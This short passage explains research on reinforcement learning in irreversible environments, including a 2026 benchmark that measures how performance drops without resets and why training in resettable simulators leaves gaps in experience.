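Researchers are still working out how to compare these methods. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark that varies how reversible the environment is, to measure how sharply performance drops when nobody resets the program. Most reinforcement learning avoids that drop by training in simulators or laboratories where resets are easy. This is sensible while the training stays contained, though some tests of deployed AI models have not stayed contained. The program also gets no experience of situations that the simulator or laboratory did not include, and it may make its first permanent mistake in one of them.
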